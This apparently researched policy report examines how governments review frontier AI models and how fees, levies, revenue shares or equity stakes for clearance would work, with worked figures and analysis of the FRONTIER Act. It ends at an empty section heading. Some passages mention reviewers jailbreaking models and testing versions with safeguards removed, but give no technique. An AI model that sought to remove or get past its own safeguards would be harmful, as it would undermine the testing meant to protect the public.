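# Government fees and revenue shares tied to the review or licensing of frontier AI models

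## How governments review frontier models, and who pays now

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, uses the term for models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, so the models that qualify change with each new generation. Laws need a fixed threshold, usually an amount of computing power used in training. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build such models, as do Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

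Governments have begun to review frontier AI models, often before the public can use them. These reviews require money for expert staff, secure facilities and a lot of computing. In 2026 the US government held back models from two companies, which made it urgent to know whether a government could ask for money, a share of sales or company stock in return for allowing a model's release. As of early December 2026, no government appears to charge a share of revenue for reviewing a model.

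### What a reviewer tests, and with what power

Most government testing so far concerns misuse. Reviewers test how much a model could help someone break into computer systems or build a biological or chemical weapon, and how hard it is to get that help. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which can hide what the models are able to do. Developers therefore often give the government versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the US standards agency. To test the safeguards themselves, reviewers try to trick the ordinary version into answering dangerous requests, which is known as jailbreaking.

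The reviewer's legal power varies widely. In voluntary testing, a developer chooses whether to provide its model. Under a registration rule, the developer must file information with an authority, sometimes with a fee, but the authority does not decide whether the model is released. Under licensing, releasing a model without the government's permission is illegal. "Clearance" is broader than licensing because it includes any government permission or non-objection, whether or not a law requires it. The American events of 2026 mostly involve clearance in this broader sense.

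### The United States in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, does the civilian testing. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. NIST presents the results as a basis for "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement does not mention any power to stop a release.

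The White House became more involved after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order also told several agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers within 60 days. Under that framework a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get early access.

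In the order, the 30-day window comes before the model goes to the trusted partners, though press accounts often describe it as a window before launch. The partners may get the model well before the public does, so a developer that plans ahead could run the government's tests alongside its own and lose little or no time.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, the frontier-model provisions cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to a commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement through the order anyway, because he would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing statute to base it on. The order does not cite such a statute.

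Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department showed that it could get a model withdrawn without a licensing rule. It issued an export-control directive covering Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, and the directive as a ban on foreigners using it. But Anthropic had to take both models offline worldwide, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*. The company probably had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones.

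Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that a jailbreaking weakness flagged by Amazon triggered the controls. One of Axios' sources thought an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks might have prevented them.

The directive's legal basis was weak. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when it happens inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The directive may have rested on this theory, but according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export regulations are a strained fit, partly because a model's future outputs do not exist yet and so have not been released. Commerce might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the entry for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

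The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let companies and agencies use Mythos, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, June 27, 2026). Both models were available again by July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it opened the model only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, says the federal government had vetted the partners. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared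 the company for a broad launch, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration, thinks this is licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with different politics, takes the same view. Its author had called the June order an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed it. No court has to accept the label, and no statute makes it illegal to release a model that the government dislikes. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's models offline, and it would have been reckless to assume it could refuse without consequences. The label therefore describes the companies' practical position well, but not their legal position. This matters a good deal for payments, because a company under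 that kind of pressure might agree to terms that no law could impose on it.

The US government finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that it covers the hacking capabilities of advanced US models, a narrower subject than CAISI's national security testing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft in late July and sent edits. The public has not seen the framework, and in the autumn the administration declined to hand over key documents about it even after a records lawsuit, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Five Democratic senators asked the administration in an August letter what standards it applied, on what legal authority, and what recourse companies had. None of the questions Gioino lists concerns payment.

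The approach shifted towards private auditing on September 29, when Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal controls on its models, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. The companies also promised to keep their systems from hacking into others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

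Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Under the text, the steps could still be made law later.

On October 4, Trump put the federal effort under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, by naming him to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super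 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. By mid-October the task force had started work with a 120-day deadline and had told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its report is therefore due in the first half of February 2027, whether the 120 days run from the announcement or from the start of work.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

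The European Union regulates frontier models under a statute, the AI Act. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 computing operations, and must then test the model and document its risks, but it does not need permission to release the model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Although the fine can be set as a percentage of revenue, like a revenue share, it applies only to breaches, and a developer that complies owes nothing.

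Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is more like CAISI. It tests models that developers agree to hand over and has no statutory power to demand a model or block one.

### Who bears the cost

In all of these arrangements the government pays for its own staff out of public money, and the developer contributes in kind.

| Arrangement | Public money | What the developer contributes |
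| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI agreements | Commerce Department appropriations | Early access to models, special versions without safeguards, staff time |
| Framework under the June order | Existing appropriations of the agencies involved | Up to 30 days of early access, answers to technical questions |
| September accord | None announced | Internal controls, a board committee and, in all likelihood, the auditor's bill |
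| European Commission | EU budget | Documentation, its own testing, access for evaluators |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government budget | Access by agreement, staff time |

CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, less than a fifth of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates it needs under Trump's AI action plan, Axios reported. If the five developers that have testing agreements split the missing $69 million equally, each would pay just under $14 million a year. No one has proposed that split, but it suggests that a fee covering only the cost of review would be minor for companies that spend billions on computing.

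CAISI is short of AI experts as well as money. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government.

The June order did not fill the gap. Trump made its implementation subject to the availability of appropriations, and the only cost he assigned to a named department was that of publishing the order, which the Department of War was to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that this leaves it unclear how agencies will fund the new work. For example, the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump ordered it to set up.

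Developers' costs are harder to estimate. Engineers have to prepare a version of the model without its safeguards and keep it secure, because it would be more dangerous than the commercial version if malicious users obtained it. If the testers use the developer's servers, the developer probably also pays for the computing, though NIST's announcement gives no terms. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. Answering those questions takes up senior technical staff's time.

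Delay could easily cost a company more than all of this. Anthropic's models were under restriction for up to 19 days, and at least 12 days passed between GPT-5.6's limited preview and the reported go-ahead for a broad launch. A company loses sales each day it waits, and may lose customers to a rival. These losses give the government no money for testing, but they do affect what a company might be willing to pay for a faster answer.

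The September accord involves outside auditors, but press coverage of it does not give the payment terms. In ordinary company audits, the audited firm pays. If the accord follows that practice, developers will start paying cash to have their models examined, without paying the government anything.

No public document from any of these reviews requires a developer to pay for clearance. The June order contains no charge on developers, NIST mentions no payment in announcing the CAISI agreements, and neither the reporting on the export controls nor the coverage of the accord describes one. Officials and companies discussed government equity stakes that same summer, but the overlap with a restriction does not make those talks a written condition for lifting it. The main gap in the evidence is the August framework, whose text outsiders cannot check. Nothing reported about it suggests a fee, and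 the order behind it does not instruct anyone to set one.

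## Fees, levies, revenue shares and equity stakes told apart

If a government charged developers for review, the amount owed would depend heavily on the form of payment. A developer of Anthropic's size might owe $20 million under one formula and stock worth $75 billion under another.

Four questions are enough to classify a payment: what sets the amount, when it falls due, who receives it, and what happens if the developer does not pay. The name on the invoice is a poor guide, since an "application fee" of 15% of sales is really a revenue share. (The legal line between a fee and a tax is a separate matter.) These are the usual answers, though a law or contract can depart from any of them:

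| Payment | What sets the amount | When it falls due | Who receives it | If the developer does not pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat fee | A fixed price per filing or per model | With the application | The reviewing agency | The agency does not start the review |
| Hourly fee | Hours of work times a rate | After each billing period | The reviewing agency | Work stops and the developer owes a debt |
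| Levy | The agency's budget, divided among firms | Every year, even without a new model | The reviewing agency | Debt, penalties, perhaps loss of registration |
| Revenue share | A percentage of sales | After the sales, for as long as the terms last | The treasury | Debt or breach of contract, perhaps loss of permission to sell |
| Equity stake | A percentage of the company | Once, when the company transfers the shares | The treasury or a public fund | The deal fails, with or without consequences for the model |

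Flat fees, hourly fees and levies can all be cost-recovery fees, meaning that total receipts match the regulator's spending on the work. A revenue share could match that spending only by coincidence. The public fund in the last row could be a sovereign wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one for the United States in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Payments to private auditors do not fit in any of these rows.

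People sometimes call a revenue share a royalty, but a royalty goes to an owner, such as a landowner who lets a company pump oil in return for a share of each barrel. A government that tests a model does not own it, so the government needs some other justification for claiming part of the model's sales.

### The formulas

Let C be the yearly cost of the review programme, n the number of developers in it, R one developer's revenue, and T the total revenue of all n developers.

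- Flat fee = a fixed price, or C ÷ n if the developers split the cost equally
- Hourly fee = hours of review × hourly rate
- Levy divided by revenue = C × (R ÷ T)
- Revenue share = rate × charge base, where the charge base is whatever sales the terms cover
- Equity stake = fraction of the company × value of the company − any price the government pays for the shares

The levy and the revenue share are easy to confuse because both grow with a developer's sales, but they differ when every developer's revenue doubles. Under the levy, R and T both double, so each bill stays the same and the agency still collects C. Under the revenue share, every bill doubles and so does the government's income, even if the reviewers have done no extra work.

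An hourly fee matches the amount of review work more closely than a levy does, but it makes the agency's income less certain. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, a $100 million programme has to bill 250,000 hours a year, the work of about 140 full-time reviewers. If developers submit fewer models than expected, the agency still has to pay those reviewers, so it must raise the rate, find public money or let staff go. A levy avoids this problem by charging every firm each year, even those that submitted nothing.

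### A worked example

Suppose five developers fund a $100 million programme, somewhat more than the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs. The figures are illustrative, but the largest developer, A, has Anthropic's finances. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or $67.8 billion over four such quarters. Developer B is roughly as large as OpenAI, and the other three are invented.

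| Developer | Yearly revenue | Equal flat fee | Levy divided by revenue | 15% revenue share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $67.8 billion | $20 million (0.03% of revenue) | $56.5 million | $10.2 billion |
| B | $40 billion | $20 million (0.05%) | $33.3 million | $6 billion |
| C | $10 billion | $20 million (0.2%) | $8.3 million | $1.5 billion |
| D | $2 billion | $20 million (1%) | $1.7 million | $300 million |
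| E | $200 million | $20 million (10%) | $0.17 million | $30 million |
| Total | $120 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $18 billion |

The levy costs every developer about 0.08% of its revenue. A revenue share that only covered the programme's cost would need about the same rate. At 15%, the rate in the 2025 arrangement over AI chip sales to China, the government would collect 180 times what the programme costs.

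For developer A, 15% of revenue is also about equal to its adjusted operating profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, was 15% in the third quarter. A 15% revenue share would have taken all of that profit. Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which the revenue share would have increased to about $3.1 billion.

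An equity stake, by contrast, takes no cash from the company. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A 5% stake would have been worth $75 billion at that price, or a little over seven years of the revenue share if sales stayed constant. The valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so Anthropic would have needed to issue about 950 million new ones to give a government 5%. If the government paid nothing and the company's value did not change, each existing share would fall from $83 to $78.85.

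The value of a stake can change sharply and quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*), which would make a 5% stake worth $48.25 billion. On the first day of trading the shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), which would have put the stake above $100 billion. They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which would have reduced it to about $88 billion. A government could not easily plan a testing budget around an asset this volatile. It might also wait a long time for cash, because Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) and the government would have to sell shares to raise money.

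"Five percent of the company" is also ambiguous, because shares can carry different rights. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public, Class A shares carry a vote and a claim on the company's value. Class N shares have the same economic rights but generally no vote. The founders' single Class F share has 50.1% of the general voting power and no economic rights. A government that only wanted money could take shares like Class N. Taking a share like Class F would give it a lot of control, but would not be a payment in any ordinary sense.

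### What counts as revenue

A rate means little until someone defines the charge base. Here is what a 15% charge would yield from the same company under different definitions:

| Charge base | Size of the base | 15% of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third-quarter 2026 revenue × 4 | $67.8 billion | $10.2 billion |
| The same, after cloud resellers' cuts | $61.0–63.8 billion | $9.2–9.6 billion |
| The same, US sales only | About $45 billion | About $6.8 billion |
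| Revenue from October 2025 to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Revenue in calendar 2025 | $4.6 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit, third quarter × 4 | $10.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Operating profit, third quarter | None (a loss) | Nothing |

The choice of year matters more than any subtler accounting question. Tax offices like to use the last full year because its accounts are final, but Anthropic's sales have grown so fast that its 2025 revenue is about a fifteenth of its current annualized revenue. Even the third-quarter figure may be too low, since *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, puts the company's annualized revenue at $80 billion by the end of October. A charge on current sales, corrected once the accounts are final, would follow the business more closely but would also mean more paperwork and disputes.

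Cloud resellers are another difficulty because AI companies count sales through them differently. Many customers buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon or Google, which keep part of the price. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the reseller's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some such sales. One of Axios' sources estimated that switching to OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the sale.

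In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales on their platforms, according to a Reuters calculation cited in 龙's Chinese news report *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. If a customer pays $100 and the government charges 15% of revenue, a developer that records the full $100 as revenue, as Anthropic does, owes $15, or almost 18% of the $84 it keeps. A developer that records only the $84 owes $12.60 on the same sale. This difference matters more now because cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

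OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's accounting method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to the same Chinese report. Anthropic replied that it follows the accounting rules. Under a revenue share, each company would probably prefer the method that produces the lower figure. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by writing their own definition of revenue instead of using the one in the company's accounts.

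About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a news item on a Chinese financial site, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The US-only row in the table assumes that this proportion still holds. A government might claim a share of worldwide revenue on the grounds that it reviewed the model once for all its users, but if four governments each took 15% on those grounds, they would take 60% of the developer's revenue. Charging only on domestic sales avoids this overlap if governments agree on where a sale takes place, which is unclear when an American company buys access and its staff in India use it.

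Google presents a harder problem because it builds its Gemini models into Search, its office software, Android and the Chrome browser. Most people who use Gemini there don't pay separately for it. A government could charge only the revenue from AI products that Google sells separately, but that would miss much of the use and give every developer a reason to bundle AI into other products. It could charge all of Google's revenue, most of which comes from advertising. Or it could estimate how much of each product's revenue is due to AI, but Google and the government would dispute the estimate every year.

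Even at a company that sells only AI, revenue comes from many models, while a reviewer clears just one. Anthropic could trace its usage-based sales, 79% of the total in the first nine months of 2026, to particular models because it charges a different price for each. The other 21% came from subscriptions that cover several models. If the terms applied only to sales of the cleared model, the developer would also gain by steering subscribers towards older models.

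A revenue share may raise little from developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its very large Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American hosting firms such as Fireworks now sell access to it. The coding company Cursor built its own model on an earlier Kimi. A 15% share of Moonshot's revenue would not include anything those American companies earn. Reviewing an open-weight model would take no less work than reviewing a closed one, and the review would arguably matter more, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A government could charge the hosts, require a flat fee before release, or review such models for free and have other developers cover the cost. The flat fee seems the worst choice for a university or non-profit that gives its model away.

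A charge on profit would spare companies that are losing money, but profit is even easier to dispute than revenue. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, although its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Most of the loss came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. Mowshowitz attributes the $80 billion loss in the first half of the year to a rise in the stock, which made the notes worth more. A charge on net profit would have raised nothing from Anthropic, even though it is one of the fastest-growing companies in the world.

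### Who finally bears the charge

The company that pays a charge may pass some of it on to others. Economists call the final division of the burden the charge's incidence, and it depends on whether the charge changes how much the seller earns from an extra sale.

A flat fee gives Developer A no new reason to raise prices, because it owes $20 million however much it sells. Its shareholders bear the cost. The exception is a fee high enough to keep some developers out of the market, because customers then have fewer sellers to choose from.

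A revenue share is a percentage of each sale. To keep the same amount per sale after a 15% charge, a developer has to raise its price by 17.6% (dividing it by 0.85). Anthropic charges $20 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from its Opus 5.5 model, which would rise to $23.53. If every seller faced the same charge and competition had already driven prices down to cost, customers would pay nearly all of it.

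Anthropic is not in that kind of market. Its price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reported, perhaps because competitors were cutting their own prices. A 15% charge on third-quarter revenue would have been $2.5 billion, about four times that reduction. If only American developers paid the charge, customers could switch to Chinese open-weight models on American servers, and the developers would have to absorb most of it. They would also absorb it for a while on fixed-price contracts. A reasonable guess is that shareholders would bear most of a charge on one company and customers would bear a good part of a charge on the whole industry, but no one has measured either share.

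An equity stake comes at the expense of existing shareholders, including employees who hold stock, because their share of the company shrinks. It gives the company no direct reason to raise prices, since its costs do not change.

Small developers fare worst under a flat fee. In the worked example, developer E pays 10% of its revenue and developer A pays 0.03%. These percentages somewhat overstate the burden on a company able to train a frontier model, because it has probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, and the $20 million fee is small by comparison. But the fee would be a serious obstacle to a company that builds on someone else's open model and needs the result reviewed.

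Proportional charges can hurt young companies, which often lose money while they grow, even though the charges look fairer. In 2025 Anthropic had $4.6 billion of revenue and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. A 15% revenue share would have added almost $700 million to the loss.

Exemptions are the usual remedy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says many of the rules his company has supported exempt developers with low revenue or low training costs (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). An exemption needs careful design when the charge is large. Suppose companies with revenue below $500 million pay nothing and the others pay 15% of all their revenue. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million then owes about $75 million, so it would do better to stay below the threshold. If the charge applied only to revenue above $500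 million, the same company would owe $150,000.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. A flat fee would give his complaint some force, but a levy split in proportion to revenue would not, at least financially, since the largest developer would pay the most. However the payment is calculated, small companies would still need staff to prepare models for testing and answer reviewers' questions.

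### When a payment is linked to clearance

A payment and a clearance can be connected by a written condition, by an understanding that nobody writes down, or only by timing. Three tests help to separate these possibilities:

1. Does the government withhold clearance if the developer does not pay?
2. Does the amount depend on whether the developer gets clearance?
3. Does one official decide both the payment and the clearance?

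A "yes" on its own is not always worrying. An ordinary application fee gets a "yes" on the first test because the agency won't review a model, and so can't clear it, until the fee is paid. But the developer pays the same amount whether or not the model is cleared, and the official who tests the model has no say in the price. A share of a cleared model's sales gets a "yes" on the second test, whatever the parties call it, because the government earns nothing from a model it blocks. The third test matters because an official who controls both decisions can trade one for the other without leaving a written record.

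The tests are most useful in cases where the label and the substance differ. The three that follow are inventions.

#### A revenue-based levy capped at cost

A statute charges each developer 0.1% of its revenue but caps total receipts at the programme's cost of $100 million. For the five developers above, 0.1% would raise $120 million, so the agency reduces every bill by a sixth.

Clearance depends on payment if a developer that does not pay the levy loses its registration and cannot submit models without one, but not if the unpaid levy is only a debt that the agency can collect in court. While the cap applies, the amount of the levy has almost no connection to clearance, because a newly cleared model may raise its developer's bill the next year, but the other developers' bills fall by the same total. The statute sets the rate, so no official negotiates both the amount and clearance.

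This is a cost-recovery levy, even though each bill looks like a percentage of sales. If the five developers' combined revenue dropped below $100 billion, the cap would no longer apply and the levy would become a small revenue share. An extra $1 billion in sales from a cleared model would then bring the agency an extra $1 million. The cap also depends on how the agency's spending is accounted for, because an agency that can label any spending as review can raise its own limit.

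#### A "voluntary" payment for faster review

An agency reviews every model free within 60 days. For $5 million, it promises an answer within 10.

If a new model would add 5% to the sales of a developer like A, or about $9 million a day, waiting 50 days for clearance would cost it over $460 million in sales. Such a developer would pay the $5 million without much thought, so "voluntary" is a poor description of the choice, even though clearance comes whether or not it pays. A young company might not have the $5 million, and its model would then come out seven weeks after its competitor's.

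On the second test, the amount depends on clearance if the developer pays only after a favourable answer or gets a refund after a refusal, but not if the agency keeps the money whatever it decides. On the third test, it matters who controls the free queue, because an official who both collects the $5 million payments and assigns reviewers to that queue can increase demand for the fast service by letting the free one get slower. Sacks has warned of long queues for AI testing and approval, and an agency that sells places near the front has less reason to shorten them.

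The payment gets the developer a faster decision, and it does not secure approval as long as the agency keeps the money after a refusal. Paying would be much closer to optional if the law set a fixed deadline for the free review that was short enough to be workable for developers.

#### Shares given weeks before clearance

Suppose the government has restricted a company's model. The company gives the government 5% of its stock for free, and three weeks later the government lifts the restriction. Neither the share agreement nor the clearance letter mentions both the model and the shares.

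Timing alone cannot settle the first test, because the company may have fixed the safety problem in those three weeks. Better evidence would be a draft agreement that made the transfer conditional on release, or a competitor with a similar model that offered no shares and waited much longer. Without such evidence, the link remains unproven to an outsider.

The result of the second test is mixed, because the number of shares is fixed but their value is not. If clearance raises the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 2%, the government's 5% stake gains $1.5 billion. The government therefore profits from its own decision even if nobody struck a bargain, and it will profit again each time it clears another model while it holds the stock.

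The third test is the easiest for outsiders to check, because official documents are usually signed. If the same cabinet secretary negotiated the shares and signed the clearance, nothing in the procedure would have prevented a trade, though this does not prove that one took place. Coincidence is much more believable if a separate agency cleared the model under published criteria and its staff did not know about the share talks.

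## Fees in laws and bills on frontier AI

One American law and one bill would charge developers of frontier models for the cost of administering rules. The law is New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the bill is the FRONTIER Act, which is in the U.S. House of Representatives. Neither would charge developers for testing a model.

### The FRONTIER Act's registration fee

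Section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make large frontier developers register with the Commerce Department. They could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The requirement would begin a year after the bill became law or 90 days after a company first qualified, whichever was later.

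To qualify, a company must have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the past 36 months, it must also have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developer E in the earlier example, with $200 million in yearly sales, would have to register if it had met the $1 billion spending threshold. The revenue test counts all revenue of the company and its affiliates, so it doesn't require working out how much of Google's advertising income is due to Gemini.

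The disclosure statement lists the company's names and office addresses, its major owners and three contact people, and the company renews it every year. It includes nothing about what a model can do. Section 4(k) gives officials no power to reject a complete statement, so this is registration rather than licensing, even though operating without it would be illegal.

The fee must be "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". "This subsection" means section 4(k), so the fee would pay only for the register. The wording points to cost recovery, but the bill has no explicit ceiling and no formula for dividing the cost among developers. For example, if the register needed two officials and some software, at $500,000 a year, and ten developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $50,000. There may be fewer than ten, since Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor,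 described the targets as a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A developer that did not register, gave false information or paid late would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is more than enough to make a company pay a $50,000 fee, but it is a very small punishment for developer A, which takes in $10,000 of revenue about every five seconds.

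Developer A would worry more about an injunction. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce any part of section 4, including registration, and a judge could presumably order an unregistered company to stop operating its models until it filed and paid. Section 4 also has a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, though a court might decide that the specific $10,000 penalty applies instead to registration offences.

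#### Work the fee would not pay for

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing private reviewers, and criteria for deciding when a modified model needs a new risk assessment. After that, the office would review every incident report from developers, oversee the private reviewers, and settle disputes over what companies may redact from published reports.

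None of this falls under section 4(k), and the bill has no clause appropriating public money for the work. The first registration fees would also come late, at least a year after enactment and about six months after the rules were due. Congress could fund the office through an ordinary spending bill, or Commerce could move staff from elsewhere. CAISI is the obvious source of staff, but it is already short-staffed and the bill does not mention it.

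#### The power to stop a model

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The fee is not connected to this power. The suspension order would have to include the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger passed.

This would leave an official less room to bargain over payment than the informal American clearances of 2026 did. An official who wanted company stock in return for lifting an order would have to write that into the criteria, where Congress would see it within three days and a court could eventually strike it down. Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for the government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still restrict models on other grounds, and it might try to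 justify an export control that way.

#### Status

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer pressed House leaders to act immediately on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer but none had reached the floor.

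### Reviews that developers would buy privately

Private firms would do most of the examining under the FRONTIER Act. Each year, every large frontier developer would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework, and could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

"Very large" frontier developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that Commerce licenses to assess AI developers. A developer counts as very large if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months. Roughly, the auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while the IVO judges whether those promises were good enough. The bill defines good enough as a level of safety at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

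An IVO would work continuously and report to Commerce and the developer at least every six months. Its assessments would cover models the developer uses only internally. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether they were adequate. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. It would refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

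Commerce would license IVOs but not models, and a developer could release a model without waiting for an IVO's approval.

The bill requires the developer to "retain" an IVO but sets no price, so the developer would presumably pay whatever the two agreed on. A team of 20 specialists at $500,000 each per year would cost $10 million a year, which is 200 times the illustrative registration fee but only 0.015% of developer A's revenue. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments at any time, for example after a serious incident. The developer would presumably pay for these if it received the order, but the bill does not specify who would pay if the order went directly to the IVO.

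Two provisions affect what IVOs charge. IVOs would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, so they could spend much less on insurance. They would also compete for clients. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, praises this competition because it would let IVOs improve their methods and Commerce could revoke the licence of any IVO whose work failed in practice. Competition could also reward the IVOs that are easiest on their clients, which the bill addresses with independence rules.

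The bill sets no application fee for IVOs, although Commerce would have to study each applicant's methods, staff and finances before licensing it. The public would therefore pay for that review, while developers would pay for the much easier task of keeping a list of their addresses.

### New York's assessments

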